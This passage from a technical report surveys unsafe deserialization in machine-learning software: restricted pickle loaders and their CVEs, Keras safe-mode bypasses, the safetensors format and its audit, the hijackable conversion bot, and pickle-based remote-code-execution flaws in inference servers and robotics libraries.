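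Flair (2025) released version 0.15.1 on 5 February, a week after PyTorch 2.6, to fix compatibility with that release. HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) later described a vulnerability, CVE-2026-3071, in which flair loads one type of language model with the protection off. HiddenLayer emailed the maintainers in December 2025 and again in February 2026, and published the flaw two weeks after the second email. It then affected every version from 0.4.1 to the latest.

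Part of flair would remain unsafe even with PyTorch's protection on. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-76843 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions 0.15.0 and 0.15.1 also contain a loading function that calls pickle directly. PyTorch's default does not affect that call.

Like Flair's maintainers, gimdonghui turned the protection off, citing compatibility with PyTorch 2.6. The change, made in March 2025, altered two lines in a copy of the Coqui speech library (gimdonghui, 2025, *Fix*). Other projects adopted the restricted loader, though not always quickly. The developers of ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running ONNX models, were still converting their last calls to it in May 2026 (adrianlizarraga, 2026, *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls*).

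The default was still worth the disruption. Most of the repositories in the survey needed no exception, and the default would have blocked a malicious upload found in November 2026. But if an allowlist omits too much of what a library needs, the library's maintainers may find it easier to disable restricted loading than to extend the list, which leaves their users with no protection.

### An allowlist for each library

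Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to solve this problem by giving each library its own allowlist. They reasoned that a harmless model file calls only what it needs to rebuild an object of the library's model class. The library's source code shows most of what such an object can contain, and it is public, while the program that trained the model usually is not.

PickleBall reads the source code without running it and makes two lists, one of callables that a file may import and a much shorter one of those it may also call. It builds them as follows:

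1. PickleBall puts the library's model class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks whether the class has the special method that tells pickle which function will rebuild it. If so, PickleBall adds that function to both lists and puts the types of the function's arguments in the queue.
3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class itself to the import list. It then queues the subclasses and the types of all the attributes.
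4. It repeats the second and third steps until the queue is empty.

For flair, this produced 1,186 permitted imports and 62 permitted calls. The flair models in the test used only 34 of the imports and 6 of the calls, so the lists permit far more than those models needed. Keeping the two lists separate limits the damage, because a file can use a class on the import list to create an empty object but cannot call it freely.

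The source code does not show every attribute an object may have, because Python lets a program add new ones at any time. Many models contain data that was needed only for training, such as settings for the training method. PickleBall therefore replaces a forbidden import with an inert placeholder so that loading can continue, and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Twelve flair models with such leftover training data loaded and worked normally.

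Kellas and colleagues counted a harmless model as loaded only if it also gave the same answer to a test input as it did with ordinary pickle:

| Library | Models | Loaded by PyTorch's loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
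| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| All | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

Both loaders also blocked all 84 files in the malicious collection, including the third of them that turned out to be harmless. On the same files, the scanner ModelScan wrongly flagged 16 harmless models and missed nine malicious ones. Restricted loading thus caught more attacks here, but it also made more harmless models unusable.

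YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent naming, which should be easy to fix, since some models refer to the library's code by a shortened name that does not match the list. Qin and colleagues instead blame the models' use of customised and potentially harmful callables such as `getattr`, which would be much harder to allow safely.

Of the other seven models that failed, four used an attribute added after the object was created, and one needed an old class that the library kept only for compatibility. The two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but opened a second pickle while running, and PickleBall refused a callable in it.

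PickleBall added an average of 2.6% to loading time compared with the version of pickle written in Python. Programs normally use a faster version written in C, so the slowdown in practice could be larger. Making the lists took at most 30 seconds per library and is necessary only when the library changes. But Kellas and colleagues first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, in places where their analysis tool could not follow it. They also used PyTorch's own allowlist for the parts of PyTorch that the tool could not analyse.

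Sayar and colleagues found that the types declared in Java application code were too general for a useful allowlist. PickleBall's results suggest that a useful allowlist is easier to build for machine-learning libraries, at least when the class of model to be loaded is known in advance.

An attacker could try to do harm with only the permitted callables, by calling them in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments, much like a Java gadget chain. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or PyTorch's loader, but neither their design nor their tests rule one out. The malicious files in their collection call plainly dangerous functions, which an allowlist stops easily. In 2011, Slaviero escaped an allowlist of four functions by fetching parts of permitted objects to reach other functions, a technique that both modern loaders prevent. Attackers would now have to search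 the lists for a usable combination, and PickleBall's longer lists give them more callables to combine.

### Flaws in PyTorch's loader

PyTorch's own loader has had two serious flaws, both found by the researcher Ji'an Zhou. The first, CVE-2025-32434, became public on 18 April 2025. Zhou showed that a model file could run code even when the weights-only option was on. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) notes that PyTorch's official documentation described this option as safe, and that people used it for that reason.

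NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. PyTorch's developers fixed it in version 2.6, which also made the option the default. That version came out 11 weeks before the flaw became public, so anyone who had upgraded promptly was already protected from it. It exposed programmers who had switched the option on in an older version and believed that this was enough. Hugging Face's Transformers library now requires version 2.6 or later to load these files, a change Cyrilvallez recorded in *Force torch>=2.6 with torch.load to avoid vulnerability issue*.

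The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, is a parser error. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (27 January 2026), the loader did not properly check some of a file's instructions and declared sizes. A crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code that way. An allowlist cannot prevent this attack because the file does not need to name a forbidden callable.

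PyTorch's developers fixed the second flaw in version 2.10. Fixes take longer to reach people who get PyTorch through their operating system. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the packages in two releases of Debian, a version of Linux, as still vulnerable. One of these packages contains PyTorch 2.6, which has the new default and the first fix but not the second.

### Keras and its safe mode

Keras models are vulnerable mainly because of the Lambda layer, which lets programmers insert their own functions into a neural network. Keras saves these functions as Python bytecode, the compiled instructions that Python runs. The security company Corgea points out that Keras's documentation describes this as "potentially unsafe".

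Keras's protection, called safe mode, refuses to rebuild Lambda layers from a file. It is on by default for the newer `.keras` format. But it works quite differently from PyTorch's loader. PyTorch permits a short list of callables and refuses the rest, while the documented purpose of safe mode is to refuse one dangerous feature. In effect, that is a denylist with a single entry, and researchers have found several ways around it:

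| Flaw | Made public | What went wrong | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | March 2025 | A crafted file could make Keras call functions of the attacker's choice | 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | September 2025 | Keras ignored safe mode for files in the older HDF5 format | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2026-1462 | February 2026 | A Keras file could bring in an attacker's TensorFlow model, which could run code when someone used it | 3.13.2 |
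| CVE-2026-12481 | July 2026 | Keras could rebuild Lambda layers if a program left the safe-mode setting unset | None listed in July 2026 |

CVE-2025-1550 could be exploited without a Lambda layer. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) dates it to 11 March 2025. The advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025), recommends that users who cannot upgrade load only models from trusted sources. Python's developers had given the same advice about pickle in 2003, and Keras's safe mode was meant to make that advice less necessary.

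It is debatable whether the HDF5 case was a flaw. Keras's documentation did say that safe mode applied only to the newer format. But a programmer could turn safe mode on, load an HDF5 file and get no error or warning, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's entry on CVE-2025-9905 (2025). The researcher who reported this asked several colleagues, all security specialists, what they would expect, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The survey was tiny and informal, but if specialists misread the documentation, other users probably will too.

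The flaw with the TensorFlow model also bypassed safe mode without a Lambda layer. Aikido's *keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) described what appears to be the same flaw on 9 February and listed every version from 3.0.0 to 3.13.1 as affected. The CVE entry, OSV's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026), did not appear until 13 April and lists only version 3.13.0. Someone who relied on that entry alone could have concluded that an older, vulnerable version was safe.

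The July 2026 flaw was in the Lambda check itself. Keras distinguishes between safe mode on, off and unset, and the check in version 3.14.0 wrongly let Lambda layers through when the setting was unset. Corgea warns that the flaw affects the main loading function and other Keras functions that programs use to rebuild single layers and copy models. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481 keras* (2026), last changed on 6 July, lists no fixed version.

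## Safetensors and the replacement of pickle

Restricted loaders keep pickle but limit what a file can call. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores only tensors and a list describing them, so a file has no way to call anything. Few popular new models come with pickle files, but many older ones still do, often alongside a safetensors copy of the same weights.

### The layout of a file

A safetensors file has three parts, set out in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*:

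1. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, the length of the header.
2. The header is text in JSON format. It gives each tensor's name, the type of its numbers, its shape, and where its data begins and ends.
3. The rest of the file contains the numbers themselves, one tensor after another.

Take a tensor named "w", a 2-by-2 array of 32-bit numbers. Each number needs four bytes, so the data needs 16. The header reads:

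`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

"F32" means 32-bit floating-point numbers. The two offsets count from the start of the data, not the start of the file, so the data for "w" begins at byte 0 and ends just before byte 16. The header has 57 characters, which makes a file of 81 bytes:

| Position in the file | Length in bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 8 | The number 57 |
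| 9 to 65 | 57 | The header |
| 66 to 81 | 16 | The four numbers, first row first |

Hugging Face's own library would write a slightly longer file, because its code (*tensor.rs* on docs.rs) adds spaces to the end of the header until the header's length is a multiple of eight bytes. In this example, the padded header is 64 bytes and the whole file is 88 bytes.

In a pickle file, a name such as `date` makes Python look up a class that the file can then call. In a safetensors file, a name such as `w` is only a label that the program uses to find a tensor. The number type must come from a fixed list. The header can also include free-form notes, but only as plain text, which the loader ignores.

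The safetensors format leaves out the model's architecture, so a model may still come with Python scripts. Storing the weights in a safe format does not make those scripts safer.

Hugging Face's developers considered existing formats before they made a new one, in a comparison they call "very personal and probably biased". These were their main objections:

| Existing format | Objection |
|---|---|
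| HDF5 | Its library has about 210,000 lines of code, against about 400 for safetensors, and has had memory errors |
| SavedModel | It is specific to TensorFlow |
| Protobuf, which ONNX uses | Files cannot exceed 2 gigabytes |
| MessagePack, which the Flax library uses | A program cannot efficiently load only part of a model |
| NumPy's compressed archives | They lack a 16-bit number type common in machine learning, and a small file can expand to fill the memory |

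Most of these objections concern size, speed or convenience. A format that was merely safe would have been easier to find.

### What the loader checks

Even a data-only format needs a parser that rejects malformed files. The safetensors loader makes four main checks before it hands over any tensor:

| Check | In the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The header has at most 100 million bytes and fits inside the file | 57 bytes | A huge header that exhausts the computer's memory |
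| Each tensor begins exactly where the previous one ended | "w" begins at 0 | Data hidden in gaps, and tensors that overlap |
| The length of the data matches the shape and number type | 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 | Reading past the end of a tensor |
| The last tensor ends where the file ends | 8 + 57 + 16 = 81 | A second file attached to the end of the first |

PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes the header limit as protection against denial of service, meaning attacks that make a program unusable without taking it over. The rule against overlaps also helps, because it means loading should never take more memory than the size of the file. Without it, a header could list a thousand tensors that all point to the same gigabyte of data, and a program that copied each one into memory would need a thousand gigabytes.

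The third check has to handle tensor shapes so large that the product of their dimensions exceeds the largest number the computer can hold. The result can wrap around to a small number, making a false shape appear to match the data. The loader detects this overflow and rejects the file.

The loader does not check the weights, which may include infinities or NaN (not-a-number) values. The specification requires the header to begin with a curly bracket, but the developers have disabled the check for this in the source on docs.rs.

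### Why it loads faster

Speed probably helped safetensors spread as much as safety did. A program can memory-map the file, treating the bytes on disk as if they were already in memory, and avoid an extra copy that PyTorch's usual loading seems to make. The header gives the position of every tensor, so the program can also load a single tensor, or part of one, without reading the rest.

This is most useful for large models that run on several graphics processors, each of which needs only its share of the weights. According to Hugging Face, the time to load the language model BLOOM on eight processors fell from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

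On a smaller model the gain depends on what one measures. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* gives times for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images:

| What the program loaded | PyTorch file | Safetensors file |
|---|---|---|
| 500 megabytes of weights | 173 milliseconds | 3.5 milliseconds |
| The complete image generator | 2.7 seconds | 2.0 seconds |

The weights loaded about 50 times faster, but the user's wait fell by only a quarter. The loading test probably measured the time to map a file already in memory, since reading 500 megabytes in 3.5 milliseconds would require more than 140 gigabytes a second, far more than a disk can deliver. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports a speedup of about 100 times, which presumably depends on similar conditions.

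Some users cared more about speed than safety. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) quotes a developer who told a sceptic that the point was not so much precaution as that safetensors files "are loaded much faster".

### The audit of 2023

Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library before Hugging Face made it its default format. Accounts of who commissioned the audit differ slightly. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) lists EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, as the client. In the joint announcement, EleutherAI says Hugging Face ordered the audit in collaboration with EleutherAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Neither document states who paid.

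Two consultants worked on the audit from 20 to 24 March 2023, with access to the source code and documentation. They examined whether a malicious file could run code or crash a program, and whether the format was defined precisely enough for different parsers to read the same contents from a file. They ran automated tools, reviewed the code manually, and wrote tests that saved random tensors and checked that they loaded unchanged.

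Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings, none of high severity. By the time they published the final report on 3 May, they had reviewed Hugging Face's repairs and counted nine of the ten as resolved:

| Finding | Severity | What Hugging Face did |
|---|---|---|
| The loader did not compare the tensors' positions with the length of the file | Medium | Made the loader refuse files with extra data at the end |
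| Size calculations could overflow | Medium | Added a check |
| Few tests used hostile files | Medium | Added tests |
| Requests for part of a tensor could go beyond its shape | Low | Added a check |
| The rules for the JSON header were ambiguous | Low | Improved the documentation |
| The library could install with outdated, vulnerable components | Low | Specified versions |
| The script for converting PyTorch files loaded pickles without restriction | Undetermined | Added a warning and a request for confirmation |
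| The loader accepted empty tensors | Informational | Forbade them, then reversed this because PyTorch produces them |
| Saving could crash on malformed notes | Informational | Removed the cause |
| The loader accepted infinite and undefined numbers | Informational | Documented this |

The first finding mattered most because it allowed polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. Keras's newer format is a ZIP archive, and programs that read ZIP archives can open one even when other data precedes it. The same file could therefore load as a harmless model in a safetensors reader and as a backdoored model in Keras. Trail of Bits demonstrated the technique by publishing its report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four example polyglots.

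The JSON problem was similar because JSON's rules do not specify how a parser should handle duplicate names. Hugging Face's loader rejects a file that contains them. Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last entry and a popular Go parser uses the first, so two programs could load different tensors from the same file. Hugging Face now forbids duplicate names in its specification but warns there that other parsers may not enforce the rule.

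Trail of Bits recommended going further by replacing JSON with a purpose-built binary encoding and adding a version number and an identifying signature at the start of the file. Hugging Face has kept the original layout, which has no version number or signature.

The overflow could crash a program but was unlikely to let an attacker take it over, because Hugging Face wrote the library in Rust, a language that normally stops a program when it tries to read outside an array. Trail of Bits rated the library's memory safety "strong" but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation "weak".

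The three organisations announced that the audit had found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. That fairly describes the loader, but the auditors had found a flaw in the conversion script that would let a file run code. They left its severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its hub. Trail of Bits and EleutherAI both acknowledge that a week's work by two people cannot establish that a library has no other flaws.

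### Becoming the default

Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, already loaded safetensors files in preference to pickles if the user had installed safetensors. After the audit, Hugging Face made safetensors a standard part of Transformers. It planned to save new models in the format by default a few months later, once enough users had a version of Transformers that could read it. By April 2026 safetensors was the default format for distributing models on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

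The new default did not convert models already online, so Hugging Face also offered a conversion service. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including somebody else's. The service downloaded the PyTorch file, converted it, and sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner could accept, reject or ignore. Casey and colleagues date the first recorded conversion to 7 November 2022. From March 2023, the requests came from an official account called SFconvertbot.

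### The weakness in the conversion service

A program has to load a pickle before it can convert it. Hugging Face's conversion service used the script that Trail of Bits had examined, which called PyTorch's ordinary loading function without restrictions, so anyone who submitted a malicious model could run code on the service. Trail of Bits had recommended adding a warning first and, in the longer term, either using PyTorch's restricted loader or removing the script. Hugging Face added the warning, which may help someone who runs the script by hand but has no effect on an automatic service.

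HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published on 21 February 2024, showed that the weakness remained. The researchers submitted a PyTorch model containing test code to the conversion service. The code ran on the service, which then sent out a pull request as usual. The service compared the sizes of the old and new files to catch bad conversions, but the test code ran before this comparison and could disable it.

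The researchers also got the service to contact a server outside Hugging Face. SFconvertbot's access token was available to the same program, so an attacker could have stolen it and proposed changes to any repository under the bot's name. HiddenLayer did not take the token. The researchers built an imitation of the service on Hugging Face and found that a change made by one submission also affected later ones. On the real service, an attacker could probably have tampered with every model converted afterwards and stolen the tokens of users who converted private models.

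The altered models would have been valid safetensors files, so they could not have run code during loading. But the attacker could have chosen any weights, such as ones that make a face-recognition model always let one person through. Owners would have had trouble noticing, because nobody can compare two sets of weights by eye, and a request from an official bot offering a security improvement looks trustworthy.

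Google and Microsoft were among the organisations that had accepted the bot's changes. For one of its image models, which had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, Google had accepted only one pull request, a conversion from the bot. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model. The company, which sells protection against malicious models, raised the possibility that someone had already compromised the service, but presented no evidence of this.

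HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing so that Hugging Face could shut the service down or add safeguards. HiddenLayer's account includes no reply, and it is unclear what Hugging Face changed. Casey and colleagues noticed 131 conversions in their sample on 27 March 2024 alone. They suspect that Hugging Face had just released a repaired version of the tool, but they found no concrete evidence.

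The restricted loader would have blocked HiddenLayer's model, though Ji'an Zhou later showed that the versions then available had a serious flaw. A safer service would also run each conversion in a new, isolated container that holds no credentials, and have a separate program send the pull request. A malicious model could then compromise its own conversion without affecting anyone else's model.

### How developers responded

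Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors but had received changes in 2024. The first adoptions came six days after the format's release, when a safetensors contributor added it to the repositories of the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa. By the end of August 2024, roughly 400 of the repositories had a safetensors file. Of the 418 changes that added such files, 95.7% came from the conversion service.

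Across the whole hub, the service had sent 43,596 pull requests to 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9% of the requests and left 83.5% open. The share accepted rose from 12.7% for requests made in 2023 to 30.6% for those made in 2024. Owners accepted 93% of requests from Hugging Face's own staff.

Casey and colleagues take the open requests as a sign that most developers either do not trust the tool or do not want to use it. But many requests may be open simply because the owners never saw them. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model, and many owners had probably stopped looking at their repositories. Adoption was much higher in the sample of 1,032 repositories, which included only those still maintained.

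Some owners had reasons to hesitate. Only 27 pull requests had comments from at least two people, and in these the main concern was whether the converted model still worked. Owners reported corrupted files, missing files and worse results. In one case, the converted file behaved like the original model instead of the version the owner had trained further.

Models that use the same tensor in two places are a known difficulty. Pickle can record that the two are the same, but safetensors forbids overlaps, so two names cannot point to the same data and the software has to restore the link after loading. Hugging Face's developers said the tool compared the outputs of the old and new models, but not their intermediate results.

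Casey and colleagues also read 418 discussions on Hugging Face, GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow. Many developers asked how to load the new files. Others said their model behaved differently after conversion, which the researchers think may be a problem with the format itself. Errors in conversion seem more likely, because a safetensors file stores the model's numbers unchanged. The researchers did not test any of the models, so their study does not establish the cause.

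### How much pickle remains

Two measurements of pickle's share on Hugging Face look as if they show a collapse, but they cover different groups of models:

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories included | All popular ones online in March 2025 | Popular ones created from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Number of repositories | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| Share with at least one pickle model | 44.9% | 9.3% |
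| How the researchers identified pickle | File extension | File extension, then scan results or direct checks |

Both teams counted a repository as popular if it had at least about 1,000 downloads a month. The second figure shows that most publishers of popular new models no longer include a pickle file, but it doesn't show whether anyone deleted the old pickle files.

The difference in method probably explains little of the gap. In Qin and colleagues' survey, 580 of 10,125 files with a suspicious extension, or about 6%, did not need pickle. If Kellas and colleagues overcounted to a similar degree, the true share in March 2025 would still have been over 40%.

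Neither team measured the share of all popular repositories that contained pickle in 2026. If every repository in the first survey stayed popular and kept its files, adding the new ones from the second survey gives a rough estimate of 32%, or about 8,400 of 26,700 repositories. The true figure could well be lower, because people lose interest in old models, and the estimate leaves out repositories created between the two surveys.

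Downloads give a different impression again. In March 2025, repositories with pickle models had 2.1 billion downloads a month:

| What the repository offered | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|
| Both pickle and safetensors | 1.70 billion |
| Pickle without safetensors | More than 400 million |

Transformers loads the safetensors file when a model has both formats, so many of the 1.70 billion downloads probably involved no pickle. The other 400 million downloads are the greater concern, because those users had no safetensors version to load. Pickle was the only format for 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, and for more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

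### Why the old copies stay online

The conversion service added a safetensors file and left the original in place. Casey and colleagues found that 98.7% of the repositories that had used the service still had their PyTorch file. Owners gain little by deleting it, since storing a public model on the hub costs them little or nothing. Deleting it can also cause failures, because older software may not be able to read safetensors, and programs that load the PyTorch file by name stop working without it.

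But the old file still endangers anyone whose software loads it. An attacker who took over the owner's account could replace only the pickle, and users of the safetensors version would notice nothing. Deleting pickles from widely used repositories would remove this danger but break some old programs. A hub could also keep the files but require users to ask for them explicitly, much as NumPy did with pickled arrays.

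Some models are hard to convert to safetensors because their files store a whole Python object, which contains more than the format can hold. Many of the models that PyTorch's restricted loader rejects are of this kind. To convert one, the publisher has to separate the weights from everything else and make sure that users have the code to rebuild the model.

### The move to the PyTorch Foundation

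On 8 April 2026 Hugging Face handed safetensors over to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation now holds the project's trademark, code repository and governance. Hugging Face's two main safetensors developers still lead the daily work, and the format and existing functions did not change.

The handover lets Hugging Face's competitors rely on the format without depending on the company. Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face call the move a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default" in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

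PyTorch is the main obstacle to that goal, because its standard save function still produces pickle. Hugging Face is working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch can save and load models directly in safetensors. If safetensors became the default, researchers who don't choose a format would stop producing pickles. The change would be simplest for finished weights, because files that save a model's progress during training often contain other Python objects, which PyTorch would have to store elsewhere.

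## Unsafe deserialization in machine-learning libraries and servers

A safer format for model files does not remove pickle from the programs that use the models. Many AI programs also send pickles to each other over a network, and some unpickle whatever arrives without checking who sent it, much as Java servers did with serialized objects in 2015. An attacker who can reach the right port, a numbered channel on which a program accepts network traffic, can exploit this without getting anyone to download a model. Unlike the attacks on Java, this does not require a gadget chain.

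### Why AI programs send pickles

A company that offers a language model to customers runs it on an inference server, a program that keeps the model in memory and answers requests. The largest models do not fit on one graphics processor, so the server divides the work among several processes, sometimes on several machines. These processes constantly exchange requests, settings and tensors, all of which are Python objects.

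To send such an object as JSON, a programmer has to decide how to represent each field and write matching code to rebuild the object at the other end. Pickle needs only one line of code at each end, whatever the object contains. Many inference servers pass messages with the ZeroMQ library. Its Python version, pyzmq, has a `recv_pyobj` function that receives and unpickles a message in a single call. A programmer can use it without typing "pickle", and according to Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, documentation rarely warns about the risk.

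This is harmless if only the server's own processes can reach the port. Whether others can reach it depends largely on the address the program listens on. A program listening on localhost accepts connections only from the same machine, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them from every network the machine belongs to, which may include the internet. A server spread over several machines cannot use localhost, and 0.0.0.0 works everywhere without anyone having to choose a specific address.

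### TorchServe and Llama Stack

TorchServe is PyTorch's program for running models as a service, and Amazon and Google have also offered it to their cloud customers. In October 2023 the security news site The Hacker News (2023) reported three flaws in it, which researchers at the security company Oligo had found:

| Flaw | Severity out of 10 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No CVE number | Not scored | The management interface accepted connections from other machines by default |
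| CVE-2023-43654 | 9.8 | TorchServe could limit the sites from which it fetched models, but by default it permitted all of them |
| CVE-2022-1471 | 9.9 | SnakeYAML, a Java library that TorchServe used, could run code when it read a settings file |

Together, the first two flaws let a stranger make the server fetch and run a model of their choice. The third was the older kind of Java deserialization flaw. YAML is a text format for settings, and SnakeYAML let a YAML file specify which Java classes to build. HKCERT's *ShellTorch flaws expose AI servers to code execution attacks* explains that an attacker could upload a model with a malicious YAML file, so the attack could work even if the model's weights were harmless.

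The Hacker News reported that version 0.8.2 fixed the flaws, but Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, warned in *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library* that the update did not resolve CVE-2023-43654. It told administrators to restrict the permitted sites themselves. An administrator who only installed the update may therefore have remained at risk. Public exploit code exists for both flaws with CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PyTorch TorchServe*.

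Oligo found the next case in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* describes how the standard code for running a model received objects with `recv_pyobj`, which unpickles incoming data, so anyone who could reach the port could run code on the machine. Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) lists no known exploitation.

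A later report by The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. The lower score is based on the assumptions that the attacker already has some access rights and can do only limited damage. The second assumption is hard to accept because the flaw lets an attacker run arbitrary code, which can do whatever the server itself can.

### How the flaw spread by copying

Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other inference servers and disclosed the findings together in November 2025. Some of the resemblance came from copying. In SGLang, a popular server whose listed users include xAI, LinkedIn and several cloud providers, the vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", a reference to another popular server. Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

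The evidence for copying is weaker elsewhere. The copying that Oligo documents starts with vLLM, and Oligo cites no file copied from Meta's Llama Stack, although The Hacker News named Meta's flaw as the root cause. Two teams sending Python objects through ZeroMQ could easily have made the same mistake independently. Oligo also suggests that AI coding assistants spread the pattern by repeating common examples, which is plausible, but Oligo did not test it.

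Copied code is harder to repair than a shared library. When Apache hardened Commons Collections, the Java library behind the best-known attacks of 2015, every project that used it could install the new version. A project that has copied a file has no such link to the original, and its developers may never hear that the original had a flaw. Each team had to discover and fix the problem separately, and they did so in different ways:

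| Inference server | What the developers had done by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data-only format |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Kept pickle but added a signature check |
| vLLM | Declined at first to repair an old component that was off by default; a later version, 0.10.0, is listed as patched |
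| SGLang | Made incomplete repairs |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | Nothing; it is a research project |

The flaws varied in severity. In vLLM, the flaw affected only models split across several machines, and only the older of the two engines. The secondary machines unpickled whatever the primary machine sent them. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an attacker therefore had to take over the primary machine first or redirect traffic on the local network. Oligo counts the flaw as fixed because the newer engine does not have it. In May 2025, vLLM's maintainers said they had decided not to fix it, though vLLM (2025) now lists version 0.10.0 as patched. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity "high".

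Oligo rates the severity of the TensorRT-LLM vulnerability at 9.3, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) rates it at 8.8, describes the attack as requiring local access to the server, and lists no known exploitation. GCVE (2025) lists all versions before 0.18.2 as affected, so the fix came in that version.

SGLang had the longest series of these flaws. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two more places where SGLang unpickled network messages from anyone. One was in the part that generates images and other media, and the other was in a system for spreading work over several machines. A third flaw was in a script that replays crash records, and an attacker could exploit it only by getting the script to read a malicious file. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) rates the first flaw 9.8 and notes a proof of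 concept. SGLang's developers fixed all three in version 0.5.10.

*SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (CERT/CC, 2026) followed two months later. One of the new flaws was another call to pickle on incoming messages, in a component that listened on 0.0.0.0 by default. Another involved dill, an extension of pickle that can also store functions, and affected only servers whose owners had turned on an optional feature for custom functions. SGLang's developers had been fixing unsafe calls one at a time, and researchers kept finding more. CERT/CC had notified the project on 2 April, but by 18 May it had received no reply and there was no patch.

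### Hugging Face's own libraries

Hugging Face, the company that created safetensors, also used pickle for network messages in its robotics library, LeRobot. The library lets a robot leave heavy calculations to a more powerful computer. According to Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference*, a "policy server" on that computer runs the model to work out the robot's next movements, and a client program on the robot carries them out. The server and client exchanged pickled data without encryption or authentication.

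An attacker on the network could run code on either machine. They could steal passwords and model files, as on other servers, but could also take control of a robot and cause physical harm. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official CVE record, rates the flaw 9.3 and lists every version up to 0.5.1 as affected. As of April 2026, it noted a proof of concept but no attacks.

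A researcher called chenpinji had reported the flaw in December 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). LeRobot's developers acknowledged the risk in January and said they needed to rewrite almost all of that code, which had begun as an experiment. Steven Palma, who leads the project, said that LeRobot was mainly a research tool and that "deployment security hasn't been a strong focus until now". Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck, who found the flaw independently, noticed comments in the code that suppressed an automated security checker's warnings about the pickle calls, so someone had apparently seen those warnings.

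LeRobot's developers planned to fix the flaw in version 0.6.0, according to VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC*. Hugging Face released that version on 7 July 2026 but did not mention the flaw in its long announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), so users could not tell from the announcement whether the update had fixed it.

NVIDIA's robotics library, Isaac-GR00T, had a similar problem. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that let an attacker without a password run code as root, the account with full control of the machine. NVIDIA issued an update.

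Other libraries had the problem in the code that opens checkpoints. PyTorch's restricted loader protects that code only if the library uses it. On 30 July 2026 Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of software flaws and passes them to the vendors, published *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026). PyTorch Image Models is Hugging Face's collection of image-recognition models and the code to run them. A malicious checkpoint could run code on the machine of anyone who opened it with the library.

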